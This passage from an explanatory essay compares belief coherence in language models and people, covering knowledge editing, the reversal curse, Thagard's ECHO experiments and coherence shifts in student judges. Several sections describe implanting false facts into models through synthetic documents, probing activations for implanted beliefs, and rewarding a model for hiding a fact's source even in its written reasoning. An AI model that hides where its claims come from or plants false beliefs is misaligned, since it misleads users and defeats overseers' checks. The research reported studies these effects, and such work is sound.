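The early experiments of this kind used knowledge editing, a family of methods that make a model give a new answer to a particular question. One well-known method, ROME, alters a small part of the model's parameters. Researchers usually checked that the model still gave the new answer when the question was reworded, and that unrelated answers stayed the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, also checked whether the model's other answers changed where the edit implied they should, and called these implied changes ripple effects.

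One edit by Cohen and colleagues gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Afterwards, the model should name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, and Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Its answer for Prince's mother should stay the same. Cohen and colleagues generated thousands of edits like this from a public database. They counted only the edits that had worked, and only the follow-up questions for which the model could already supply the necessary facts.

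Average accuracy after editing was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model. These averages overstate how well the methods work because they include an easy test that models nearly always passed. It checked whether an edit about Prince also applied to "Prince Roger Nelson". On tests of other logical consequences, models did much worse when the subject was popular. GPT-J, edited with ROME, passed 53.8% of these tests for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on each edit.

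Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures for each of three models edited with ROME and found the old answer in only 20–27% of them. In the rest, the model wrote something like "unknown", named the wrong thing or produced unrelated text. If a model stored its facts separately, it should have kept giving the old answers. The edits therefore affected neighbouring answers, but often not in the way the new fact required. This may reflect the damage done by a crude editing method more than links between beliefs.

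Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the word "Imagine", worked better than editing. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. So the model could work out many of the consequences when the fact was in the prompt, but changing the stored fact did not have the same effect. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models do worse as the number of logical steps between the edit and the question increases. Some later methods, such as ChainEdit (cited in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, 2026), use logical rules to spread an edit to related facts. If the rules come from outside the model, success has the same limitation as the corrected answers in BeliefBank, because the rules produce the consistency that a belief system should produce by itself.

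### Links that work in one direction

Thagard's constraints are symmetrical, so it shouldn't matter which of two linked propositions someone learns first. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that what language models learn in training often lacks this symmetry.

"The Reversal Curse" reports training GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In one set of 30 facts the name always came first, and in another set the description did. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The table gives the accuracy on new questions.

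| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model that had learned that Daphne Barrington directed a particular film could not name her when asked who directed it. It gave her name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Using other models, adding more facts, or including other facts in both orders made no difference. When the original sentence was in the prompt, however, models could reverse it easily.

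Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern for real people. They asked GPT-4 to name a parent of each of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they gave it the parents' names instead, it identified the celebrity children only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This result is more tentative, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text names the celebrity before the parent, or the parent before the celebrity.

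W has no one-way links. "Daphne Barrington directed the film" and "The film's director is Daphne Barrington" express the same proposition, so a model should accept both or neither. If a tester treats them as two elements, the positive constraint between them should be about as strong as possible. Yet training the model on one of them did not teach it the other. A tester would therefore conclude that the model had the belief if the questions all began with the name, and that it didn't if they all began with the film.

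These results conflict with Thagard's theory less directly than they seem to, because his constraints concern acceptance and these questions test recall. People can recite the alphabet forwards much more easily than backwards without doubting the order of the letters. A fairer test of acceptance would include both names in the question, as in "Did Daphne Barrington direct 'A Journey Through Time'?" Berglund and colleagues also point out that a model could have inferred the reversed fact without its answers showing it.

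*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the problem partly to the training objective. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Their models did far better on reversed questions. But this method supplies the second direction as extra training text, so the answers become more useful without showing that the model can infer one direction from the other by itself. GPT-4.1 had difficulty completing marriages given from only one side, which suggests that the problem lasted into 2025.

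### What ought to change

To grade the consequences of changing a belief, a tester must know what they should be. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is often unclear, because editing a model is a form of belief revision, which philosophers have debated for decades. According to one classical approach, someone who has to give up a belief should give up the one with the least explanatory power and informational value. This approach is similar to Thagard's theory, but it leaves many cases unresolved.

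Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. It could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or that both come from somewhere else, and the new fact doesn't determine which. The right conclusion can also depend on the model's other beliefs, which the tester may not know. And if the Moon were made of cheese, no one could say what would follow for the history of the solar system or the Apollo missions. So a model that gives an unexpected answer after such an edit hasn't necessarily reasoned badly.

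Editing also leaves out information that people would use. A typical edit changes the model's continuation of "The Space Needle is in" to "London" and gives no source or context. A person who read that the Space Needle is in London might suspect a mistake or a joke, or wonder whether someone had built a replica.

To avoid the ambiguity, Hase and colleagues built an artificial setting in which every question has a right answer. They generated noisy sentences from a database of facts, trained language models on them from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gives the exact probability each related claim should have after an edit. The language models' probabilities consistently differed from these, and the edits generalised poorly to related beliefs, so ambiguous questions can't explain all the failures of editing. However, the result concerns small models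 and edits to single facts, and later work has given models much more to learn from.

### False facts in forty thousand documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and tested how far each one spread and how well it held up when challenged. They sorted the facts by plausibility.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
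|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Syria's government crushed an uprising in December 2024 |

For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. They then tried three ways of getting the model to accept the fact.

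- **Prompting.** Another model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **Mechanistic editing.** They broke the description into single-sentence claims and edited each into the parameters with AlphaEdit, a newer relative of ROME.
- **Synthetic document finetuning.** A language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true. The researchers trained Llama on these and on an equal number of ordinary web pages.

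One of the egregious false facts is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 175°C). To test how generally the model applied this fact, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, where the temperature matters. They also asked about heat safety in commercial bakeries, a causal implication of the baking temperature, and for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

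Models that had learned a false fact from documents or from a prompt usually answered in line with it, though less often for egregious facts in practical tasks. The false facts could also affect answers on distantly related topics. For instance, the inverse cube law influenced a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Beliefs from the English documents also appeared in answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Mechanistic editing failed to produce beliefs that spread, as it had in the first ripple-effect tests two years earlier.

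The difference between training on documents and prompting was much larger when the researchers challenged the model. They told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the false fact, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while models trained on documents mostly kept affirming it unless it was egregious.

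More reasoning didn't help either. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens and changed sides while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about cakes, it mentioned the usual advice of 350°F but still settled on 450°F. Training may partly explain this, since Slocum and colleagues suggest that current methods may not reward models for questioning deeply held beliefs.

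The model with the inverse cube law was less consistent. It used the law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. In Thagard's terms, the proposition was on the accepted side in one conversation and the rejected side in another. Someone who tested this model only with physics problems would have recorded a successful change of belief.

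### Why some facts resisted and others spread

The egregious facts were fragile, which suggests that other beliefs made them harder to accept. An inverse cube law of gravity, for example, conflicts with many other beliefs. Under such a law, a slight disturbance would send a planet spiralling into its star or off into space, so the Earth could not have stayed in orbit for billions of years. The law should therefore be hard to accept, like the claim in the table that conflicted with ten well-supported beliefs.

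But repetition could also explain the resistance. The inverse square law appears in so many texts that 40,000 documents may not outweigh them, even if the model connects the law to nothing else. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to a false answer predicted how well the false fact would take hold, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation on most measures. That probability reflects both repetition and support from other beliefs. To separate them, a researcher could compare facts that are equally familiar but differ in how much depends on them. Sherlock Holmes's address is very well known, for example, but little else would change if he had lived on another street.

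Another, simpler explanation for the spread of the more plausible facts is that the model read about their consequences in training, so it didn't need to infer them. The training documents were based on descriptions that included supporting evidence and consequences as well as the central claim. Slocum and colleagues included these partly to solve the problem that Hase and colleagues had raised, since a description can specify, for instance, whether an inverse cube law would change the length of the year.

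One example of this difficulty is the subtle claim that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When someone asked whether a finance degree should include psychology and neuroscience, the trained model recommended both. It cited an invented researcher, an invented brain-imaging study and a hedge fund that had improved its predictions by 23%. The model had applied its training material to a new question, which a reference book cannot do, but all of this evidence was already in the description of the claim.

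The rough estimates are even harder to interpret. When asked about tuition income from degrees in psychology and finance, the trained model estimated $66 million. The mechanistically edited model, which ignored the Fibonacci claim, estimated $23 million, but so did the prompted model, which used the claim. The trained model's higher estimate may therefore not be a consequence of the belief. The judge was also instructed to count a rough estimate as following the false fact only if the answer contained specific details of the false account. A model that worked out an untaught consequence without mentioning any of those details could therefore get no credit.

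Slocum and colleagues also varied the diversity of the documents while keeping their number at 40,000. Diversity made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the fact in indirect ones. They conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the fact into its existing knowledge. But varied documents also mention more consequences, so the result fits both explanations.

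In a better test, the tester would choose some consequences in advance and remove every document that mentions them. For example, the documents about cakes could leave out oven gloves, and the tester could ask what heat rating a baker's gloves need. If the trained model recommended a higher rating than a model trained on documents about something else, the change would have to come from a link the model already had.

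Another of their experiments counts against the idea that existing beliefs constrain what a model learns. The researchers added a notice to every document saying that the document was synthetic and intended to make a language model believe something false. The notice made training less effective for the egregious facts but made little or no difference for the others. The models could recognise the notice when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, yet training on the documents still changed their answers. In Thagard's theory, a source's unreliability should count against what it reports. The models had information about the documents' unreliability but apparently didn't use it while learning.

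The result was different when the researchers trained the model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend that the fact was true. Once they removed those instructions, the model no longer gave the false answers. This fits the idea that a model can keep a character's claims separate from its ordinary ones.

### What truth probes can detect

A model might learn to repeat a claim while internally treating it as false, and its answers alone can't rule this out. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained a probe on the model's activations for 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects, then applied it to the implanted facts. For most of the facts implanted through documents or prompts, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. The exceptions were mainly egregiously false claims.

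The same prompted models quickly abandoned their claims when challenged, so the probe may detect what a model is treating as true in the current conversation rather than what it would keep maintaining. The reversal of the true version also doesn't prove that the two claims constrain each other. For example, the description of the inverse cube law explicitly denies the inverse square law, so the model may have learned the denial separately.

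The researchers then tried a stricter test, adversarial probing, which looks for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. The probe identified most of the false facts, but it failed on all five about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and on three of the five about earlier events.

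A difference in the activations may reflect something other than disbelief. The synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe seems to have relied partly on whether a statement seemed normal or unexpected. It also responded to features associated with hypothetical scenarios, which may be closer to disbelief. When Slocum and colleagues left the implanted true facts out of the probe's training, the probe identified more of the implanted false facts, probably because it could then use any trace of synthetic text as a sign that a statement was false.

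To test coherence, it would be more useful to apply a probe to the consequences of the changed belief. After training a model on the higher cake temperature, a researcher could check whether the probe also classified statements about oven gloves differently. But a probe that works on simple statements may fail on negated ones, as Herrmann and Levinstein found.

### Facts placed in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new round of training for each false fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would accept any fact placed between special markers in its instructions. They generated about 10,000 false facts and several hundred documents for each. During training, every document followed a prompt containing its fact. They then tested the model, a version of Qwen3-8B, on facts it hadn't seen.

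This avoids the main problem with the earlier experiment, because the training documents taught the model nothing about the consequences of the new facts. In one test, the new fact was that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the model assumed the year was 2023 and answered 28. Another model was given the same fact and told that Apple's own history puts its founding in California in 1976. It answered that a rebranding in 2006 had caused the confusion. The model had invented a hypothesis to protect the claim, much as someone might add one to save the arson story.

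Sutradhar and Roger measured the belief rate, the share of answers that rely on the fact without mentioning the markers or the instructions as its source. The rate on simple questions rose with the number of facts used in training.

| Model | Belief rate on new facts |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.09 |
| Trained on 100 facts | 0.65 |
| Trained on 10,000 facts | 0.86 |

The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the task easier. On false claims from two public collections, including Cohen and colleagues' collection, the rate was only about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and about 0.6 after 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, so much of its apparent belief was closer to following instructions.

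The new model resisted push-back less than models trained on documents about a single fact did. In one set of conversations, a user twice told the model that it was wrong. The new model still held the false fact at the end of 47% of these conversations, compared with less than 1% for the original model.

Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates a model's intermediate activations into the words most associated with them. They took the top ten words at the point where the model had just read the fact and counted how many expressed falsity, such as "wrong" or "mistaken".

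| Model | False fact | True fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about this fact | 0.006 | not reported |
| Trained on documents about another fact | 0.324 | not reported |
| Trained to accept facts in the prompt | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The new model seems to process a false fact between the markers like a true one. But training also weakened the signal for false statements elsewhere in the instructions, from 1.74 words to about 0.3. The model may partly have learned to stop flagging false statements, especially between the markers, without coming to believe them. It was also no more likely to defend facts with a weaker signal through the two rounds of push-back.

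The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact and never mentioning its source, even in its written reasoning. This raised the belief rate and increased the share of facts that survived pushback to 55%. But they warn that the reward closely matches their main measure of belief, so the model could have learned to hide where the fact came from without believing it any more. The same problem would arise with a model trained directly to get a high coherence score.

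This method can't show that stored beliefs constrain one another, because the new fact is always in the prompt and the model can reread it. The document experiments avoid this problem by changing the model's parameters, but the documents may also teach the consequences. An experiment could avoid both problems by storing a fact through training and testing only consequences that the training left out.

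The combined test would also need to check facts that should stay the same. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 invented things, such as a mineral called "orrenite", were real or fictional. On average, the original model gave them a less than 1% probability of being real. Across 25 models, each trained on documents about one unrelated false fact, the average was 34%, while confidence in real things hardly changed. A model trained to accept facts in the prompt gave an average of 12%. No constraint in Thagard's theory connects Apple's founder with the existence of orrenite, so the test should count a change like this as damage rather than belief revision.

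## How human belief networks differ from those of models

A language model with a low coherence score may still be as coherent as most people. People contradict themselves, and many of their opinions have little to do with one another. A fair comparison therefore has to start with how well Thagard's theory describes human beliefs. Psychologists began testing this soon after he published the theory.

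### How well ECHO predicts people's judgments

In *Modeling an Experimental Study of Explanatory Coherence*, Schank and Ranney (1991) gave 48 people short texts about invented disputes and compared their judgments with the output of Thagard's program ECHO. In one text, Sue and Amy are trying to identify a particle. Sue thinks it is a "zipton", which would explain its charge and high energy. Amy thinks it is a "blinkon", which would explain the high energy and two other measurements. Participants rated each statement from 1 (completely unbelievable) to 7 (completely believable).

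When ECHO used settings from earlier work, the rank correlation between its activations and people's ratings was 0.67, where 1 would mean that both put the statements in the same order. The correlation rose to 0.78 after Schank and Ranney adjusted the program to fit the participants. For example, the text said that physicists "think" ziptons are common, and some people took "think" as a polite word for "know", so the researchers gave such statements half the bonus that observations get. A fit obtained by adjustment is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

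Data priority alone could also produce much of the fit. In the longest version of the texts, people rated the observations about 6.6 on average and the hypotheses about 4.3. A rule that gave every observation the same high rating and every hypothesis the same low rating would correlate at about 0.95 with the average ratings, without using any links.

People's response to new evidence is a better test of the links. Participants at first found the two hypotheses about equally believable, rating the zipton's counterparts across the texts 3.6 and the blinkon's 3.5. Schank and Ranney then added an observation that only the second hypothesis explained. Its rating rose to 4.1 and participants came to prefer it, as ECHO predicted. But the first hypothesis's rating fell only to 3.3, too small a change to be statistically reliable. Participants often treated the two as compatible, although the text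 said that they conflicted.

In 1993, Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall tested the theory on explanations of everyday events. In one of their stories, a woman is tired, has gained weight and has an upset stomach. Pregnancy would explain all three. The alternative is a separate cause for each. Van Overwalle (1997), in *Causal Explanation as Constraint Satisfaction*, summarises their results. People preferred explanations that covered more facts, needed fewer assumptions and could themselves be explained, and they rated an explanation lower when it had a good rival. ECHO closely reproduced people's ratings.

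Van Overwalle then reproduced the same four effects with a simple network that learns from examples, and it often fitted the data better than ECHO. His network adjusts its connections in proportion to its prediction errors, and language models are trained in a similar but much more complicated way. The judgments of both people and language models could therefore look coherent because of learned associations, without any process that balances constraints. The preference for simplicity also has limits. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations*, people rated more complex explanations higher when the explanations came from the real world.

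### Beliefs people bring with them

Schank and Ranney (1992), in *Assessing Explanatory Coherence*, ran a harder test using beliefs that people already had. They asked ten students, most with no formal training in physics, where a pendulum's weight would go if the string broke at the very end of a swing. The weight falls straight down because it is momentarily at rest. But one student remembered jumping off a swing and flying out in an arc, and took this as evidence that the weight would do the same.

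Coders who hadn't seen the students' ratings turned each interview into propositions and links. ECHO's activations had a correlation of 0.56 with the ratings. When two coders worked on the same interview, the activations from their two networks had a correlation of only 0.49, even for the propositions they had in common. A human-drawn network is therefore a poor standard for judging the links a language model draws, and where the two differ, the person may be wrong.

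The students also revised related beliefs. After seeing the weight fall straight down, their belief in their own wrong predictions about a child leaving a playground swing dropped from 7.1 to 4.0 on a nine-point scale. Edited models often failed to show this kind of ripple effect. But the students had seen the pendulum shortly before, so their situation was closer to that of a model with the new fact in its prompt.

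ECHO does worse when people know things that its network leaves out. *Toward an Integration of the Social and the Scientific* (Ranney and Schank, 1998) describes a text about whether children are safe at a preschool where one child has HIV. Some readers pointed out that small children bite each other, which the text didn't mention and which changed their whole view of the case. A language model has also learned far more than any set of test propositions covers, so an answer that seems incoherent may fit a belief the tester didn't ask about.

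People's beliefs can fit their arguments more closely when they draw the links between propositions themselves. In another experiment, 20 people wrote out their arguments about abortion, some on paper and some with a program called Convince Me, in which they entered their propositions and links. The correlation between their ratings and ECHO's activations was 0.81 with the program and 0.34 on paper. The program's users had a better fit even before they saw ECHO's feedback. Ranney and Schank also remark that anyone who tried to make all their beliefs coherent would never get anything else done.

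### How a verdict changes the evidence

Thagard's constraints work in both directions, so a conclusion can affect how acceptable the evidence seems. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, tested this with 54 students who acted as judges. In the invented case, a software company called Quest sues an investor, Jack Smith, for libel after he criticises it online and it goes bankrupt. The two sides disagree on six points. For example, Quest compares the Internet to a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, while Smith compares it to a telephone system, which isn't.

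Before hearing about the case, the students rated similar claims about other companies and people, or about the Internet in general. Then they read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments. Of the 48 students in the main analysis, 26 found for Quest and 22 for Smith. Although the case was evenly balanced, 75% of them rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

| | Before the case | After the verdict |
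|---|---|---|
| Average support for Quest's arguments (−5 to 5), students who found for Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| The same, students who found for Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |
| Average correlation between positions on the six points | 0.06 | 0.42 |

Students came to see even the arguments with no obvious connection as belonging together, a change psychologists call a coherence shift. At first, they found both analogies for the Internet mildly convincing, but by the end, those who accepted one usually rejected the other.

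Some of the increase could come from the case itself, which gives the six points a common subject. A later experiment therefore changed a single piece of information. Half of 64 students read that Smith had a history of honest concern about companies he invested in, and half read that he had a history of unscrupulous manipulation. Quest won 28% of the verdicts in the first group and 78% in the second. Smith's character also affected whether students thought his message was well founded and whether they thought it had caused the bankruptcy. Its effect on the newspaper comparison was in the same direction but too small to be reliable by itself.

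The same students then judged a dispute over staff bonuses at a different company, which one side compared to a newspaper and the other to a telephone company. Students who had read about the unscrupulous Smith were slightly more likely to side with the newspaper camp about who deserved credit for the company's profits. Smith's character has no bearing on that question, so the first case seems to have influenced their judgment of the second through the shared comparison.

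People's views of the facts can shift towards coherence even when they haven't committed to a verdict. Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, found these shifts in students who had postponed their decision and in students who had only tried to memorise or understand the case. In the experiments in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, people who changed their preferred verdict also changed their view of the facts to match.

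These results support Thagard's theory as a description of people but also show how coherence can create confidence without new evidence. In *Coherentist Echo Chambers*, Justin and Trpin (2025) simulated agents that ignored any information that would make their beliefs less coherent. Agents that started with a misleading but very coherent picture mostly stayed wrong, even when all the information they received was accurate.

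Someone who has just thought through a case will look much more coherent than someone who answers separate questions. A model's answers in fresh conversations are closer to the students' first ratings, which had very low coherence, so those ratings are the fairer comparison.

### How loosely political opinions hang together

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory is the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 study of political opinions. Converse asked how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others, and called this "constraint". On domestic issues, the average correlation between opinions was 0.53 for candidates for the US Congress and 0.23 for ordinary voters. When interviewers asked the same voters again two and four years later, many changed their answers in ways that looked random, as if they had never had a real opinion.

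Christopher Achen later argued that vague survey questions caused much of this instability. If he was right, surveys of people need several wordings per question for the same reason tests of language models do.

More recent studies treat opinions as networks. In 2017, Andrei Boutyline and Stephen Vaisey mapped the correlations between Americans' political attitudes and found that people's identification as liberal or conservative was at the centre. In 2016, Jonas Dalege and colleagues had proposed a theory closer to Thagard's, in which an attitude to a politician, for example, is a network of judgments, feelings and actions that influence one another and tend towards agreement. The more strongly these are connected, the harder the attitude should be to change.

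Thagard's constraints link beliefs within one mind, but correlations between opinions across a population don't establish that any one person connects them. If voters copied complete lists of opinions from their parties, their views on taxes and on gun control would correlate strongly even though no voter had considered how the two were related.

This matters even more for language models, because researchers usually get such correlations by having a model answer in the role of many different people. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real survey respondents, and the relations between its answers closely resembled those in the human data. In 2024, Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues used a human survey to map opinions on 64 topics, then gave a model one opinion to adopt. On related topics, but not on unrelated ones, the model's answers moved closer to those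 of people who held that opinion. A demographic description alone had much less effect.

The model clearly uses links between opinions here, but they may only be part of how it represents other people. A novelist can write a consistent conservative and a consistent socialist without being either. To study the model's own stated beliefs, a tester would have to leave out the personas. There would then be only one respondent, which is too few to calculate a correlation across respondents. The independent-error baseline is better for this purpose because it works with a single set of answers.

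### Probability judgments in people and models

People's probability judgments break the rules in characteristic ways. One explanation is that they imagine a few cases, count how many contain the event, and move the result towards 50% because the sample is small. If someone imagines N cases and the event occurs in S of them, the judgment is

(S + β) / (N + 2β)

where β determines the size of the adjustment. Suppose that it rains on 20% of days, half of them windy, and that N is 10 and β is 1. The average judgment will be 25% for rain, 17% for rain with wind and 17% for rain without wind. The two kinds of rainy day add up to 33%, more than rain itself. But rain and no rain still add up to 100%, because the adjustments cancel out.

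Zhu and Griffiths compared such patterns with the answers of language models available in 2024. The models' judgments deviated from the rules of probability in similar ways, and their random variation also followed the human pattern. They suggested that predicting text may involve a similar kind of sampling. Some newer results don't fit that explanation. For example, Jev's errors on negation mostly leaned in one direction, whereas sampling errors of this kind should cancel out on average. Similar failures of coherence in people and models can therefore have different causes.

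*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) compared people with two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Respondents read about a man and a woman, one a pilot and the other a flight attendant, and estimated the chance that the man was the pilot. They then learned that one of the two had talked to air traffic control, and estimated again. Both people and models updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires, given their own estimates.

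Afterwards, the respondents read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and about Person X, who said the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence. The median ratings were 3 to 4 for people, 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude. Vitali and Banaji call these ratings hypocritical because the respondents had just relied on the fact that most pilots are men when making their own estimates.

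The models' low accuracy ratings may instead be consistent with their other beliefs. In a separate experiment about doctors and nurses, both models nearly always estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If only doctors perform surgery, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, and Person X is wrong. People tended to think that some nurses do perform surgery, so they had more reason to agree with Person X, and their disapproval is harder to reconcile with their own estimates.

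The charge of inconsistency is more convincing in a pilot study about other jobs. Someone who carves a pig might not be a butcher, so the fact that most butchers are men is relevant. The models' answers were as critical of the judgment about butchers as of the one about doctors, whereas people's were milder. But the pilot study didn't collect the models' own probabilities, so it can't establish a contradiction.

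The order of the questions made a clearer difference. In the experiment about doctors and nurses, the researchers sometimes began by asking what percentage of doctors and nurses perform surgery. When they did, Claude gave a 100% chance that the person who had operated was the doctor, all 210 times. When the percentage question came last, Claude's median estimate of that chance was 95%. People showed a smaller order effect in this experiment and none in the one about pilots. These models' probabilities seem to have depended more than people's on what had already been said in the conversation.

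### Where people and models differ

Six differences matter for Thagard's test. Experiments support some of them, while others are mainly inferences from how models are built.

| | People | Language models | Basis for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between questions | Opinions and memories carry over | Each fresh conversation begins in the same state | How models are built |
| Perception | People can look for themselves | Most knowledge comes from what others recorded | Inferred from training |
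| Emotion and motive | Both affect what people accept | No agreed equivalent | Experiments on people, inference for models |
| Direction of links | Conclusions change how people see the evidence | Facts learned in training often work in one direction only | Separate experiments that measured different things |
| The believer | One person with one memory | Many personas and conversations with the same parameters | Experiments on personas, philosophy on who believes |
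| Storage | A conversation can change lasting beliefs | The conversation leaves the parameters unchanged | How models are built, supported by experiments |

People retain their current view more than an accurate record of earlier ones. In a small experiment by Holyoak and Simon, 18 students reached a verdict and then tried to recall the ratings they had given before it, two weeks earlier. The verdict was a better predictor of the recalled ratings than the original ratings were. A model can either reread its exact earlier answer or not recall it at all.

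People also depend heavily on reports, which narrows the difference in perception. Schank and Ranney's participants gave the measurements of an invented particle nearly the highest possible rating after reading about them on a sheet of paper. The student who remembered flying off a swing had first-hand experience that pointed to the wrong answer. But people can check their beliefs, as the students did when they watched the pendulum. Models with cameras or the ability to run experiments can also do this to some extent, although their observations usually don't change their parameters.

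Thagard extended his theory to emotion by giving propositions an emotional value as well as a degree of acceptance. He applied it to the trial of O. J. Simpson, the American football star acquitted of murder in 1995. His program produced a guilty verdict from the evidence alone, but an acquittal once he included the jurors' emotional attachments. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, also treat emotion and motivation as part of coherence-based reasoning. But strong feelings don't always make arguments less coherent. Ranney and Schank found no relation between people's position on abortion and how well their beliefs fitted their arguments, though with only 20 participants they could have missed one.

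Even if a model answers as people do, we can't infer that it has emotions. Claude condemned Person X more harshly than people did, but its training could have taught it to disapprove of such statements even if nothing in it resembles anger. The closest thing to a motive in a model may be a tendency to give the answers that training rewarded. That tendency could also protect a belief from evidence, as a juror's loyalty to a football star can, but for a different reason.

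The evidence on the direction of links comes from testing what models can recall after training (the reversal curse) and how people judge arguments in front of them (coherence shifts). These tests measure different things, so a model might show coherence shifts within a conversation even if it can recall the facts in its parameters in only one direction.

The last two differences affect what a tester should count as one belief system. Holyoak and Simon's students carried their conclusions from the first case into the second. Without retraining, a model can carry conclusions forward only within one conversation or through saved notes. A person's beliefs at any moment therefore correspond to the model's parameters and its current conversation together. It makes sense to measure the two separately.

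### A test for coherence shifts in models

Holyoak and Simon's experiment would work on a language model with a few changes. The case would have to be new, because the original, about Quest and Smith, may be in the model's training data. The tester would first ask the model how strong each argument is out of context, using fresh conversations and several wordings. The tester would then give the model the case and have it reason about it without giving a verdict.

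At this point, the tester would copy the conversation and ask the model to rate a different argument in each copy, so that it couldn't match one rating to another. The tester would ask for the verdict in a separate copy. Repeating this many times, with new reasoning each time, would show whether the ratings move together towards the verdict. A second series without written reasoning would show whether reading the case is enough to produce that shift.

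The tester would also need two versions of the lawsuit that differ only in the defendant's character. If a shady past made the model more likely to compare the Internet to a newspaper, the change would have to spread through several links, because the past has no direct bearing on the comparison. As a control, the tester could describe the same person to the model without mentioning the lawsuit. If the model's view of the Internet changed just as much, the shift would probably come from the negative tone of the text.

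If the ratings shifted only after the model had written down a verdict, the model might be making its later answers fit its earlier ones. A shift before the verdict would be better evidence that its judgments constrain one another, although it would also mean that the model's assessment of an argument depends on facts irrelevant to that argument. To find out whether the shift lasts, the tester could ask about the newspaper comparison again in a new conversation. The model's answer should return to what it was at first, while a student's might still favour the side that won.
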